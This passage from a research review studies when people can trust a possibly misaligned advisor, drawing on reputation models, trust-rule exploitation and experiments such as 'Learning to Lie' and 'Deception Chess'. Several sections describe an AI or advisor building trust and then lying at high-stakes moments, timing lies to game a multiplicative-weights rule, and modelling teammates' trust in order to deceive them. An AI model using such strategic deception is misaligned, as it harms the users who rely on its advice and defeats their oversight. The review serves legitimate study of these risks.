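| A | Wrong | 0.50 |

Recommending A makes her trust the AI somewhat less, even when A was right. Falsely recommending B would convince her that the AI is aligned.

An aligned AI hides its evidence for A only if the later decision matters enough. In Morris's two-round model, the decision maker chooses a point on a scale from one option to the other, and her loss is the square of its distance from the correct end. With the numbers above, and a misaligned AI that cares equally about both rounds, an aligned AI stops reporting honestly once the second decision matters about 34 times as much as the first. At α = 0.5, a factor of about 12 is enough. So the more the patient suspects the AI, the less the second decision has to matter before an aligned AI starts to hide its evidence for A.

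If the second decision matters enough, the AI's advice in the first round carries no information. When an aligned AI often says "B" to protect its reputation, "B" becomes less informative. The decision maker then reacts to it less, so a false "B" does less harm, which encourages the aligned AI to say it even more. "A" also becomes stronger evidence of misalignment, and a misaligned AI gains little by saying it because she would hardly believe it. The only equilibrium left is babbling. Morris points out that this loss of information is guaranteed only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

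His result depends on the patient suspecting that the AI wants to sell her a particular treatment. If she instead suspects that it simply wants her to do badly, like Sobel's enemy, recommending A doesn't make an honest AI look bad, because a misaligned AI would have no favorite treatment. There is then always an equilibrium in which an aligned AI tells the truth. Truthful equilibria also exist if the AI's information is perfect and it cares enough about the second round, or if it can prove afterwards what its evidence was. An aligned AI that valued honesty for its own sake, as well as the patient's welfare, would be harder to deter from telling the truth.

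An advisor's wish to look competent can also distort its advice, even if nobody doubts its aims. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies experts who want to seem well informed and don't know how good they are. In the paper's simplest example, an expert whose evidence is right 75% of the time reports it honestly only if each answer had at least a 25% chance of being right beforehand. Suppose a patient and an AI both think treatment A is 80% likely to be the right one, and the AI then gets evidence of this quality for B. A is still 57% likely to be right, so an AI that wants a good record recommends A, and the patient never hears about the evidence for B.

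### The mechanic nobody hires

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a relationship that loses all its value because the advisor cares about its reputation. The advisor is a mechanic, and only the mechanic can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine, which are equally likely. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, while a good one has the same interests as the customer. Each customer comes once and sees which repairs earlier customers got, but not whether they needed them.

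Suppose a correct repair is worth 1 to the motorist, a wrong one −2 and staying away 0, and only 1% of mechanics are bad. Bad mechanics always replace the engine, while honest ones replace it in half of all cars, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is bad. A single tune-up proves that he is good. If good mechanics were honest, motorists would hire a mechanic as long as the chance that he was bad stayed below two-thirds. Seven replacements in a row raise that chance to 56%, and an eighth raises it to 72%.

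Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car also needs a new one. If he replaces it, he gains 1 but never works again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses 2 but proves he isn't a bad mechanic. He will choose the tune-up if he values a payoff next time at more than 75% of the same payoff now. The eighth motorist can work this out, so she expects a tune-up from a good mechanic and a new engine from a bad one, whatever is wrong with her car. Either repair is worth −0.5 to her on average, so she stays away.

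But then seven replacements are enough to end his career, so he faces the same temptation with the seventh customer, and she doesn't hire him either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier customer, so nobody hires the mechanic, even though he is 99% likely to be good. If motorists couldn't see his record, he would have no reason to do false tune-ups, and each motorist would have an expected payoff of 0.985 from hiring him.

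This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic once they know he is good. Without this assumption, they may sometimes hire him, but his average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient (Wolitzky 2024, *Reputation in Markets*).

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, looked for the features that produce this collapse. Customers must be free to stay away, and when they do, the mechanic can't show what he would have done. Any conduct that makes him worth hiring must sometimes produce a result that looks bad, just as an honest mechanic must sometimes replace an engine. He must also be able to avoid that result, even if doing so doesn't help the customer. An AI could meet all these conditions if it advises each patient once and its past recommendations are public but the diagnoses behind them are private. If bad advisors always recommended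 surgery, an aligned AI would have a reason to advise against operations that patients needed.

The collapse doesn't happen if enough mechanics, more than a third in the example, are so honest that they would never do a false repair to save their reputation. A few wouldn't help much, because the other good mechanics would still be tempted to do one at the critical moment. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss is avoidable when everyone has long-run aims, as a patient who keeps returning to the same AI does. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) study other cases where people see an advisor's past actions but not the private information behind them. For example, people might see that a mechanic replaces half of all engines without knowing whether those were the ones that needed replacing. Luo and Wolitzky find conditions under which a good reputation can still bring its full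 benefit.

### Gaming a rule for updating trust

So far, the decision maker has worked out what each kind of advisor would do. A simpler method is to adjust trust by a fixed formula, but an advisor that knows the formula can time its lies to exploit it. Even if the formula isn't published, an AI can learn how people adjust their trust by watching them, as one assistant did with a human team.

The *multiplicative weights* algorithm is a standard formula of this kind. It gives each expert a weight and forecasts the weighted average of their predictions. After each round it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a fixed factor ε between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) tests it with two experts: an honest one who is right with probability μ, and a malicious one who knows the true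 answer each time and wants the forecasts to be as bad as possible. The true answer is always 0 or 1, and the algorithm's loss in each round is the distance between its forecast and that answer.

If the malicious expert has to plan all its lies before the first round, the long-run average loss is 1 − μ, the same as from listening only to the honest expert. In *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) let the malicious expert decide as it goes along, and found that it causes a higher loss with the simple strategy of lying when its weight is high and telling the truth when its weight is low.

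Suppose μ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, and both experts start with a weight of 1/2. The malicious expert lies. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's weight falls to 1/3. The malicious expert then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which returns both weights to 1/2. Then the malicious expert lies again.

| Malicious expert's weight | What it does | Share of rounds | Average loss |
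|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Lies | 20% | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | Tells the truth | 80% | 0.13 |

The overall loss is 0.227 per round, compared with 0.2 from the honest expert alone. In general, if ρ is the malicious expert's weight before its lie and ρ′ its weight after the honest expert alone was right, the loss is

1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − ρ′).

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can push the long-run loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here.

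Punishing errors more harshly makes this strategy more effective. With ε = 0.1, a lie cuts the malicious expert's weight from 1/2 to 1/11, but one mistake by the honest expert restores it to 1/2, and the loss rises to 0.265. The honest expert could be the patient's own judgment. If she loses most of her confidence in herself after one mistake, an AI that happened to be right that time can exploit her self-doubt.

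The adaptive version reacts less and less as rounds go by. In round t it multiplies the weight of an expert who was wrong by e^(−η), where η = √(8 ln 2 / t). That is about 0.79 in round 100 and 0.98 in round 10,000, so a late mistake by the honest expert no longer gives the malicious one much of its weight back. Whatever the malicious expert does, the expected total loss over N rounds is at most

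(1 − μ)N + 2√(N ln 2 / 2) + √(ln 2 / 8).

The extra terms grow more slowly than N, so the average loss approaches 1 − μ, the lowest that any rule could guarantee. For μ = 0.8, the bound is 0.32 per round after 100 rounds and 0.212 after 10,000. It takes about 2,000 rounds to drop below 0.227, the average loss under the fixed rule against the simple strategy. Few patients will consult an AI that many times, though a hospital might.

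The guarantee also weights every round equally. If an expert tells the truth in 10,000 trivial rounds and then lies in one that matters 10,000 times as much, as Sobel's enemy would, the lie barely changes this total.

### Changing the stakes or the record

A decision maker who can arrange her own decisions can give a misaligned AI less reason to wait. In the two-round example, she does best when the second decision is worth exactly twice the first, because the AI then gains nothing by choosing when to act against her. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find a similar pattern in a longer relationship, although there the receiver may be biased and the advisor has the doubts. If the possible conflict is large and the receiver's reputation is poor, the stakes should start small and grow at a rate that keeps a biased receiver indifferent between showing her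 bias now and hiding it for longer. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the stakes should be at the start and the faster they should grow.

Stakes that grow too quickly only give an enemy a reason to wait for a more important question before lying. A patient usually can't choose when she will fall seriously ill, so she may have to ask about cancer after a year of good answers about colds.

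She could instead hide which decisions matter most. Suppose one decision is worth 1 point and the other 5, and the AI can't tell which comes first. Each decision is then worth 3 points on average to the AI, so a misaligned AI lies at once. At α = 0.7 she can expect 4.65 points, compared with 4.5 if the AI knows the large decision comes second and 4.35 if it knows the large one comes first. But this fails if the question reveals the stakes, as a description of symptoms usually does. She could leave out the details that show how serious a case is, but an honest AI's advice would then be worse.

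Hiding the advisor's record from the next decision maker removes an aligned AI's reason to shade its advice in Morris's model, and it lets the good mechanic replace engines without harming his reputation. But Morris notes that a biased advisor then has no reason to behave well in early rounds, and that later decision makers can't learn which kind of advisor they have. These losses can be larger or smaller than the gain. In Sobel's model, hiding the record removes the enemy's only reason to tell the truth.

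Publishing more of the record can work better than hiding it. If motorists could see whether each past repair had been the right one, a needed engine replacement would no longer hurt the mechanic's reputation, because good and bad mechanics would make needed replacements equally often. A bad mechanic would reveal himself the first time he replaced a sound engine. This works less well when diagnoses are uncertain. In Morris's model, the decision maker learns which option was right, but an honest recommendation of A still somewhat lowers trust in the advisor, because a biased advisor recommends A even when its evidence points to B.

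A doctor who clips an AI's estimates can also limit the damage from a late betrayal, but only if she doesn't widen her limits as her trust grows. If a run of good x-ray readings raises her α from 0.75 to 0.99, the range of reports she accepts widens from 36%–64% to 8%–92%. A misaligned AI that has waited for a serious case can then get her to accept almost any estimate. She could keep the narrow limits for serious cases whatever the AI's record, but she would then make less use of an honest AI when its help matters most.

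## Laboratory experiments with people

Theorists have worked out a rule for a doctor that sets fixed limits on an AI's estimates, but most people have no such rule and must decide for themselves how far to believe an advisor. Economists and psychologists have paid volunteers to make this decision in the laboratory. The advisor is usually a person who gains from a high answer, not one who wants the decision maker to lose.

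### Too truthful and too trusting

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, had 60 students at the California Institute of Technology play a small version of Crawford and Sobel's dose game. The advisor saw a secret number S from 1 to 5 and sent the decision maker a message, also a number from 1 to 5. The decision maker then chose a number A and scored

110 − 20 · |S − A|^1.4.

The decision maker earned 110 points if A equalled S, 90 if A missed by one, and about 57 if it missed by two. The advisor's score had the same form but was highest when A equalled S + b. The decision maker knew whether the bias b was 0, 1 or 2.

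With no bias, full honesty is an equilibrium. With a bias of 1, the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether the secret number is 1 or something higher. With a bias of 2, messages carry no information in any equilibrium ("babbling"), so the decision maker should always choose 3.

In the main version, 36 of the students played 45 rounds with changing partners. The table shows how closely the numbers moved together. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

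| Bias | Secret number and message | Message and choice | Secret number and choice | The same in equilibrium | Decision maker's average score | The same in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 101.3 | 110.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 | 80.6 | 80.8 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. The theory also predicts that messages carry no information at a bias of 2, but they still rose with the secret number. Decision makers gained nothing from this extra honesty because they also believed the exaggeration in the messages, which offset what they learned. They averaged 80.6 points, and could have expected 80.8 by ignoring every message and choosing 3.

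The case for excess honesty is weaker with a bias of 1. The messages still distinguished between secret numbers from 2 to 5, which they wouldn't do in equilibrium. Yet the decision makers earned less than they would have in the most informative equilibrium, and their choices tracked the secret numbers less closely.

Wang and colleagues sorted the advisors by how many steps ahead they seemed to reason. About 18% told the truth. Another 25% named the number they wanted the decision maker to choose, which works if the decision maker believes them. A further 25% exaggerated one step more, to allow for the decision maker discounting their message. The remaining 32% played the equilibrium or the best reply to the other students' actual behaviour. Crawford attributes both the advisors' remaining honesty and the decision makers' credulity to level-k reasoning, which starts from a message's literal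 meaning.

Most decision makers were much less sceptical than they should have been to score best against the messages advisors actually sent. With a bias of 2, the best reply was to choose 2 after any message from 1 to 4, and 3 after a message of 5. The most profitable message for the advisor was 5 whatever the secret number, but some advisors sent lower ones. Advisors averaged 43 points. By the scoring formula, they would have averaged about 49 if decision makers had always chosen 3, although scores varied so much that the difference may be chance. Neither side did better than it would have done without communication.

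The experimenters also tracked the eyes of some advisors, who looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true secret number as at those for any other number. This suggests that they had trouble imagining the position of someone who didn't know the number. Their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. Guilt could cause that, but so could mental effort, and the advisors who looked most at the other player's payoffs told bigger lies than the rest.

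With a bias of 2, decision makers chose the wrong number 78% of the time. A statistical model that used both the messages and the advisors' eye movements was wrong 38% of the time, and would have raised the average score from 81 to 98. The advisors didn't know anyone would use their eye movements this way. If they had known, they could have looked at the wrong payoffs on purpose. Written advice doesn't give the reader these signs.

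In a second version, 12 pairs played together for the whole session. Here the correlation between the secret number and the message stayed around 0.5 even with a bias of 2, and a third of the advisors told the truth. Wang and colleagues think repeated play probably explains the difference, which fits the theory that an advisor tells the truth to keep a partner's trust.

### When people know the advisor's bias

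A common remedy for biased advice is to make advisors disclose what they stand to gain. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, reports the experiment in full. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some estimated the value of six jars, which held between $10 and $27, and the others advised them. The advisors could examine each jar closely and knew that all the values lay between $10 and $30, whereas the estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

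An estimator earned $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing for an error above $5. One group of advisors earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate. The other two groups earned more when it was too high, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 above the true value. In one of these two groups, a line in large bold type under the advice told the estimator about this incentive. All the advisors wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the experimenters could compare their advice with their actual beliefs.

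| Average per jar | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Advisor gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
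| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Telling estimators about biased advisors' incentive more than doubled the advisors' exaggeration, from $3.32 above their private estimates to $7.10. The advice rose by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' own estimates grew by less than $2.50. Estimators who were told about the incentive made larger errors and earned about a fifth less than those who weren't.

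The increases in exaggeration and in error were statistically significant, but the increase in discounting was not, and the fall in estimators' earnings was borderline significant. The jars held $18.16 on average, and most people guessed too low, so exaggerated advice often brought them closer to the truth. The average estimate under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but individual estimates varied widely, and this spread made the errors larger.

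A second experiment in Cain's dissertation, with 261 participants, avoided the problem by using house prices, which people didn't tend to underestimate. Each estimator kept the same advisor for four houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Biased advisors in the disclosure group had to write out by hand that they earned more from high estimates. Disclosure raised their exaggeration from about $31,000 to $52,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more, by about $26,000 instead of $11,000, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators who had been told about the bias earned 87 cents per house on average, compared with $1.37 for those who hadn't.

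Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure makes advice worse. One is *strategic exaggeration*, in which the advisor exaggerates to offset the discount they expect the decision maker to apply. The other is *moral licensing*, in which an advisor who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may feel free to do so once that person has been warned. Only strategic exaggeration requires the advisor to predict how the decision maker will respond. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

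People find it hard to ignore a number even when they want to discount it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions, such as what the population of the United States is, for a chance to win $100. Before each answer they saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. High suggestions still led to higher answers than low ones, and the warnings made no significant difference.

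A mock trial that Cain cites shows how somebody could profit when people only partly discount what they are told. The plaintiff's lawyer asked one group of jurors for between $15 million and $50 million, and another group for between $50 million and $150 million. The judge told both groups that the request was not evidence. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, the lowest amount requested in each case, so asking for more still more than tripled the median award.

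### Where disclosure does better

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments are a poor guide to real life. They think disclosure works best in the laboratory when it is unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose, and that disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in fields such as medicine. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the distinction would explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. It also suggests that people may protect themselves better against an obvious liar than against a slightly biased advisor.

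Competition between advisors may matter more than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisors who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors who deal with biased analysts every day. The laboratory estimators knew the direction of their advisor's bias but had to guess its size. In the models of a known slant, the decision maker knows the exact size of the bias.

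### Learning from bad advice

People learned little from experience in these experiments. Messages and choices moved only slightly towards the equilibrium over Wang and colleagues' 45 rounds. In the coin-jar study, everyone learned the true value after each of the last three jars, but the estimators earned no more on those jars than on the first three. Cain acknowledges that three rounds may be too few to learn from, but adds that feedback also helps the advisor. A professional advisor has more chances to learn than a client, because the advisor sees many clients and each client makes only a few such decisions.

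Peters and Scharlau (2025) had participants classify images with the help of mock AI advice, which became less accurate for part of the experiment. Participants who were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those who received neutral instructions. After the quality of the advice fell, participants reported more trust in the AI and less distrust, whichever instructions they had received.

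A general warning doesn't say which pieces of advice are wrong, so a participant who takes it seriously may reject good advice along with the bad. That could explain the worse performance, though the experiment doesn't establish it. Peters and Scharlau think the result has implications for the disclaimers that chatbots display before people use them. However, their mock AI was unreliable without tailoring its errors to the person it was advising, so the study measures how much scepticism can hurt performance but doesn't test whether an advisor could exploit it.

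### How often people do the opposite

None of these experiments shows people inverting advice on a large scale. In Wang and colleagues' game, students tended to choose higher numbers when they received higher messages, even when the bias was 2. That was reasonable, because a high message was still evidence that the true number was higher, and the sender's interests weren't completely opposed to the students'.

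Older research on conformity counted all four main responses. In experiments that Solomon Asch published in 1956, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give a wrong answer. *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) reports that when a compromise was possible, people gave the group's answer 26% of the time, chose something in between 10% of the time, and kept to their own judgment 64% of the time. Across the whole experiment, people had 984 chances to err in the opposite direction from the group, and did so once. But they could see the lines for themselves, and nobody had told them that the group might be trying to mislead them.

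The nearest thing to a study of inverters is research on *reverse psychology*, in which somebody asks for the opposite of what they want. In an example from Nail and colleagues, a teacher who has failed to make a bright pupil work harder tells him that he will "forever be in his sister's shadow". The pupil gets angry, studies hard and finishes second in the class.

MacDonald, Nail and Harper asked people in 2011 whether they had ever used reverse psychology. According to Simply Psychology's *Reverse Psychology*, an online review of the evidence, 105 of the 159 participants described an example that two independent raters accepted as genuine. On average, they said they used it more than once a month. A second study compared its reported use with that of three better-known persuasion techniques and again found it was common.

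These answers show that people think they can exploit somebody's urge to do the opposite, but not that the tactic works. A parent may remember the time a child ate the broccoli and forget the times the child left it, or the child might have eaten it anyway. According to Simply Psychology, no published study has directly tested the tactic as MacDonald and colleagues define it. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear either a direct request or its opposite, and then record what they did.

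Even a successful test would not show that distrust made people do the opposite of what they were told, because they could have other reasons. Nail and colleagues attribute the pupil's behaviour to *reactance*, an urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be threatening, or to the satisfaction of proving a disliked person wrong. Neither requires the pupil to suspect that his teacher is lying. Simply Psychology notes that making people doubt a message or its sender does not reliably produce the same resistance. Evidence that people defy orders therefore doesn't show that they do the opposite of advice they distrust.

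### A proposal for friendly and hostile chess oracles

Chess allows a more direct test of hostile advice, because it is a zero-sum game and computers already play far better than people. Miller and colleagues proposed in 2020 that researchers build two kinds of chess *oracle*, an AI that can only send and receive messages. A friendly oracle would be designed to help the player win, and a hostile one to make the player lose. The player would know the probability of getting each kind but not which one they had. The probability would be set so that always ignoring the oracle was better than always following it, so the player could benefit only by judging the advice.

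They suggest training the oracles with the method used to train AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Four AIs would take part: the player, the two oracles and the opponent. The opponent would train separately, so that it wouldn't learn to take the oracles into account. Once the oracles were good enough, people could replace the AI player.

The experimenters could measure an oracle's influence by making the player choose a move before hearing the advice. The player could then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle had suggested. The experimenters would look for the probability of friendliness below which the player stops listening. Miller and colleagues would consider a 40% threshold worse news for the use of powerful AI advisors than a 20% threshold.

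The hostile oracle's bad moves must look good to a human, because the player will stop listening if it suggests obvious blunders. It can give good advice first to win trust, but this may leave the player in such a strong position that she wins without further help. If she notices the flaw in a plan before it does any harm, she will know that the oracle is hostile.

The friendly oracle has problems too, because a hostile one can give the same advice. The best move may look strange to a human, as some perfect endgame play does, and a suspicious player may reject it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a friendly oracle may need to suggest moves that look strong as well as being strong. They also propose a version in which the player gets advice from both kinds of oracle at once, most of it from the hostile side.

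### Two games of Deception Chess

A small group of chess players tried something close to that last version with human advisors. *Deception Chess*, by an organizer named Zane, describes the first game. Alex played against a computer, with three stronger players as advisors. Zane was the honest advisor, and the other two, Aphyer and Adam, wanted Alex to lose. All four discussed the moves in an online chat for about two and a half hours.

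Alex won, but thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest advisor. He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than working out whom to trust. He avoided risky positions, took agreement among all three advisors as a good sign, and believed that every move he made had come from at least one of them. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones himself. By the end, Adam, who was also lying, was 90% sure that Zane was the honest one.

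Alex's suspicion sometimes led him to reject good advice. On move 30, Zane suggested pushing a pawn to f7, which would have led to a simple winning endgame. It looked like a sacrifice, so everyone distrusted it, and Alex moved his queen instead. He was so far ahead that it didn't matter. Zane later wondered whether he should have kept quiet about moves that looked suspicious, even when he thought they were right. Morris's model predicts that an honest advisor will face this temptation.

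On move 21, Aphyer thought that moving the queen to d5 was clearly best, and Zane supported the move. To stop Alex from playing it, Aphyer claimed that the queen could get trapped there and that Zane's suggestion was probably a plot. Alex believed this and chose a quieter move. A chess engine later showed that the danger Aphyer had invented was real, so the lie may have saved Alex from losing the game.

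Aphyer had planned to build trust with mostly honest advice and betray Alex later, much like the enemy in Sobel's model. The advice did build trust, but the computer opponent played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough.

The second game had the opposite result. The player, Max, was new to chess, while his three advisors, one honest and two deceptive as before, were all fairly strong. On move 22, a deceptive advisor called Blake urged Max to take a rook with his knight. The honest advisor, Conor, insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max was short of time and took the rook at once. His opponent captured his queen, and he lost 12 moves later. Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake was lying, although he may have become sure only after the blunder. He hadn't realized that there were two liars, but when he learned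 this, he correctly named the other one with 90% confidence.

Alex won even though he misjudged his advisors, while Max identified his correctly and lost. The ability to evaluate the moves seems to have mattered more than knowing whom to trust, but two games are too few to establish this. Max was a weaker player than Alex, and the gap in skill between him and his advisors was larger. He also ran short of time and sometimes misunderstood chess notation, which led to at least one move that nobody had intended. Any of these could explain why he lost.

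The games show that a player can win even when most of the advisors are deceptive, and that an honest advisor can lose an argument by recommending a good move that looks odd. They can't show how often either happens, or what would happen with an advisor far stronger than these. The organizers also didn't arrange comparison games in which Alex and Max played the same opponents alone or with only honest advisors. Alex thought the advice had improved his play, but nobody can tell whether he would have won without it.

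## AI assistants that learn how far people trust them

The advisors in those games had to guess how a suspicious person would react to them. An AI can instead learn this from records of how people responded to earlier advice. It can then exploit a patient's trust by lying to her, or exploit her distrust by exaggerating or telling the truth.

Somebody who wants the patient to do badly can instead aim to cause distrust, by making a good AI look unreliable so that she stops listening to it. Ignoring the AI is the safe response when it is hostile, but here it deprives her of good advice, which is what the attacker wants.

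Live experiments show that an AI can exploit people's trust and that an attacker can make people rely less on a good AI. The closest evidence on exploiting distrust comes from an AI that was set up to help.

### A trivia game with a hidden adversary

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, built an AI assistant that modelled its teammates' trust and used the model against them. They recruited 75 university students for 25 teams of three students and one AI. Each team met in person and played 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the players chose a difficulty level and answered a question separately. They then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question in a chat, and each divided "influence points" among the three players and the AI.

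Points counted only if the person or AI that received them had the right answer. If a player gave 50 of her 100 points to the AI, 30 to herself and 10 to each teammate, and only the AI and one teammate were right, she added 60 points to the team's score. Players saw the correct answer after every round, so they could learn whom to trust.

For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In the last 15 rounds, it gave whichever answers it predicted would hurt the team most. A lie could lose the team points immediately, but it also led the players to give the AI less influence later, so the AI had to weigh the immediate damage against the lost influence, as the enemy does in Sobel's model. The players knew they had to form an opinion of the AI, but they didn't know it might be hostile.

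Musaffar and colleagues compared two ways of predicting trust. The first was a psychological model, in which a player's trust in a teammate depends on how many right answers (n_s) and wrong answers (n_f) she has seen from them. Her average trust is

(1 + w_s·n_s) / (2 + w_s·n_s + w_f·n_f),

where w_s and w_f measure how strongly she reacts to successes and failures. If both are 1, a record of eight right answers and two wrong ones earns a trust of 9/12, or 75%. If failures count three times as much, the same record earns 9/16, or 56%. The model allowed players to react differently to the AI than to each other, and rescaled each player's trust to add up to 100%.

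The second model, a small neural network, used the round number, who was right in the current round and how accurate everyone had been in the previous five to predict how each player would divide her points. On teams left out of its training data, the network made smaller errors than the psychological model, which did worse than assuming that every player split her points equally. In the 2026 version of the paper, Musaffar and colleagues describe the psychological model more favorably, saying that it "does not lag too far behind" the network.

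### What the lies cost the teams

The AI with the neural network played against 13 teams, which scored significantly lower per round in the last 15 rounds than in the first ten. The other 12 teams, which faced the AI with the psychological model, also scored lower, but that drop could be due to chance. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes both attacks as effective. An online summary of the 2026 version, PaperNotes' *Learning to Lie*, gives the two drops as 24% and 15%. Harder questions don't explain the drops, since the teams chose hard questions about half the time in both phases.

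Some of the loss would have happened without any deception. While the AI was helping, it was right 75% of the time, and the players themselves were right less than half the time. Once that help stopped, a team would probably have scored less even if it had ignored the AI. The experiment had no group of teams that played the last 15 rounds without an AI, which would have shown how much of the loss came from believing lies.

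The study also had no AI that lied at random moments, so it can't show how much the trust model added to the effect of ordinary lying. The network's better results suggest that more accurate predictions let an attacker do more damage. But the two attackers also planned different distances ahead and had slightly different goals, either of which could have affected the result.

Against the network, the players became suspicious and gave steadily fewer points to the AI's answers, but they didn't learn to rely more on their best player or less on their worst. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people recognized the unreliable AI only after it had done significant harm. Players also gave the AI more influence on difficult questions, where they were least able to check it. In one chat, a player who had no idea which of two English counties was right leaned towards Hertfordshire only because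 the AI had chosen it.

This suspicion reduced the AI's influence. The scoring rule let a player give the AI no points, but she couldn't bet against it directly. The closest she could come was to give her points to teammates who disagreed with it. A hostile AI might exploit that by endorsing the right answer so that the team would reject it, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Language models in the players' place

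Musaffar and colleagues then asked four language models to divide the points in the same games. The AI's answers were replayed from the students' games, so the AI didn't adapt to the models. The models saw the players' answers, the chat and a record of who had been right in earlier rounds, but not the trivia questions, which they might have known from their training.

Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the students, while DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini scored slightly lower. All four did significantly worse in the rounds with the hostile AI. R1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step before answering, had the largest drops, mainly because their scores had been the highest before the attack. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones might do better.

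Unlike the students, the models were warned in their instructions that one or more teammates might be giving wrong answers on purpose, and were told to give such teammates no points. They still lost points, but like the students they had also lost an accurate advisor. No model played without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

A follow-up, *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), tested whether a language model could detect the hostile AI from records of the 25 teams' games. Half of the ten-round samples came from the honest phase, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 judged 82% and 81% of the samples correctly, but GPT-4o did no better than guessing.

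When given only one round at a time, models without special training classified the AI as helpful every time. After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1 mini identified every hostile round but also raised false alarms. Waiting for three suspicious rounds before calling the AI hostile was about 78% accurate. The AI in these games wasn't trying to fool an observer, but Musaffar, Singh and Bullo warn that an adversary could exploit the models' tendency to assume good intentions.

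### Making people distrust a good AI

The hostile AI in the trivia game needed the players' trust, but an outsider attacking a good AI may want people to stop trusting it. Suppose a hospital's AI reads x-rays better than the doctors, and an attacker can make it fail only occasionally. Each failure may do little harm by itself, but the attacker gains more if the failures persuade the doctors to overrule the AI when it is right.

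*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on this kind of attack. In it, 225 online participants sorted pictures of birds into nine categories with the help of an AI that was normally right 96% of the time. For each picture, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then made a final choice. The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the AI misidentified the bird. For some participants, the altered pictures were chosen at random, and for others, they were pictures that most people found easy.

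The last ten pictures were the same for everyone, with no tampering. Participants who had seen the AI fail on easy pictures agreed with it less often on these ten than participants who had seen it fail on random ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation between people. The group that saw errors on easy pictures also reported slightly less trust in the AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Errors on easy pictures probably reduced agreement more because people could see that the AI was wrong.

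The AI was right about all of the last ten pictures, so participants got the bird wrong whenever they rejected its answer. A participant whose agreement with the AI fell from 90% to 80% misidentified one more bird in ten. Participants had good reason to want help, because the pictures were fairly difficult. In an earlier test without the AI, only between a third and two-thirds of people chose the most common answer.

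The participants who lost trust were reacting sensibly, because people should usually rely less on an advisor that makes obvious mistakes. The attack exploited that habit. The procedure Lu and colleagues describe includes no warning about tampering. A participant who knew about the tampering would have had less reason to blame the AI, but still couldn't have told which of its later answers were safe to accept.

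Every participant saw the AI fail five times. The experiment shows that the choice of pictures matters, but it doesn't show how much trust the attacks destroyed overall, because it had no comparison group that saw no tampering.

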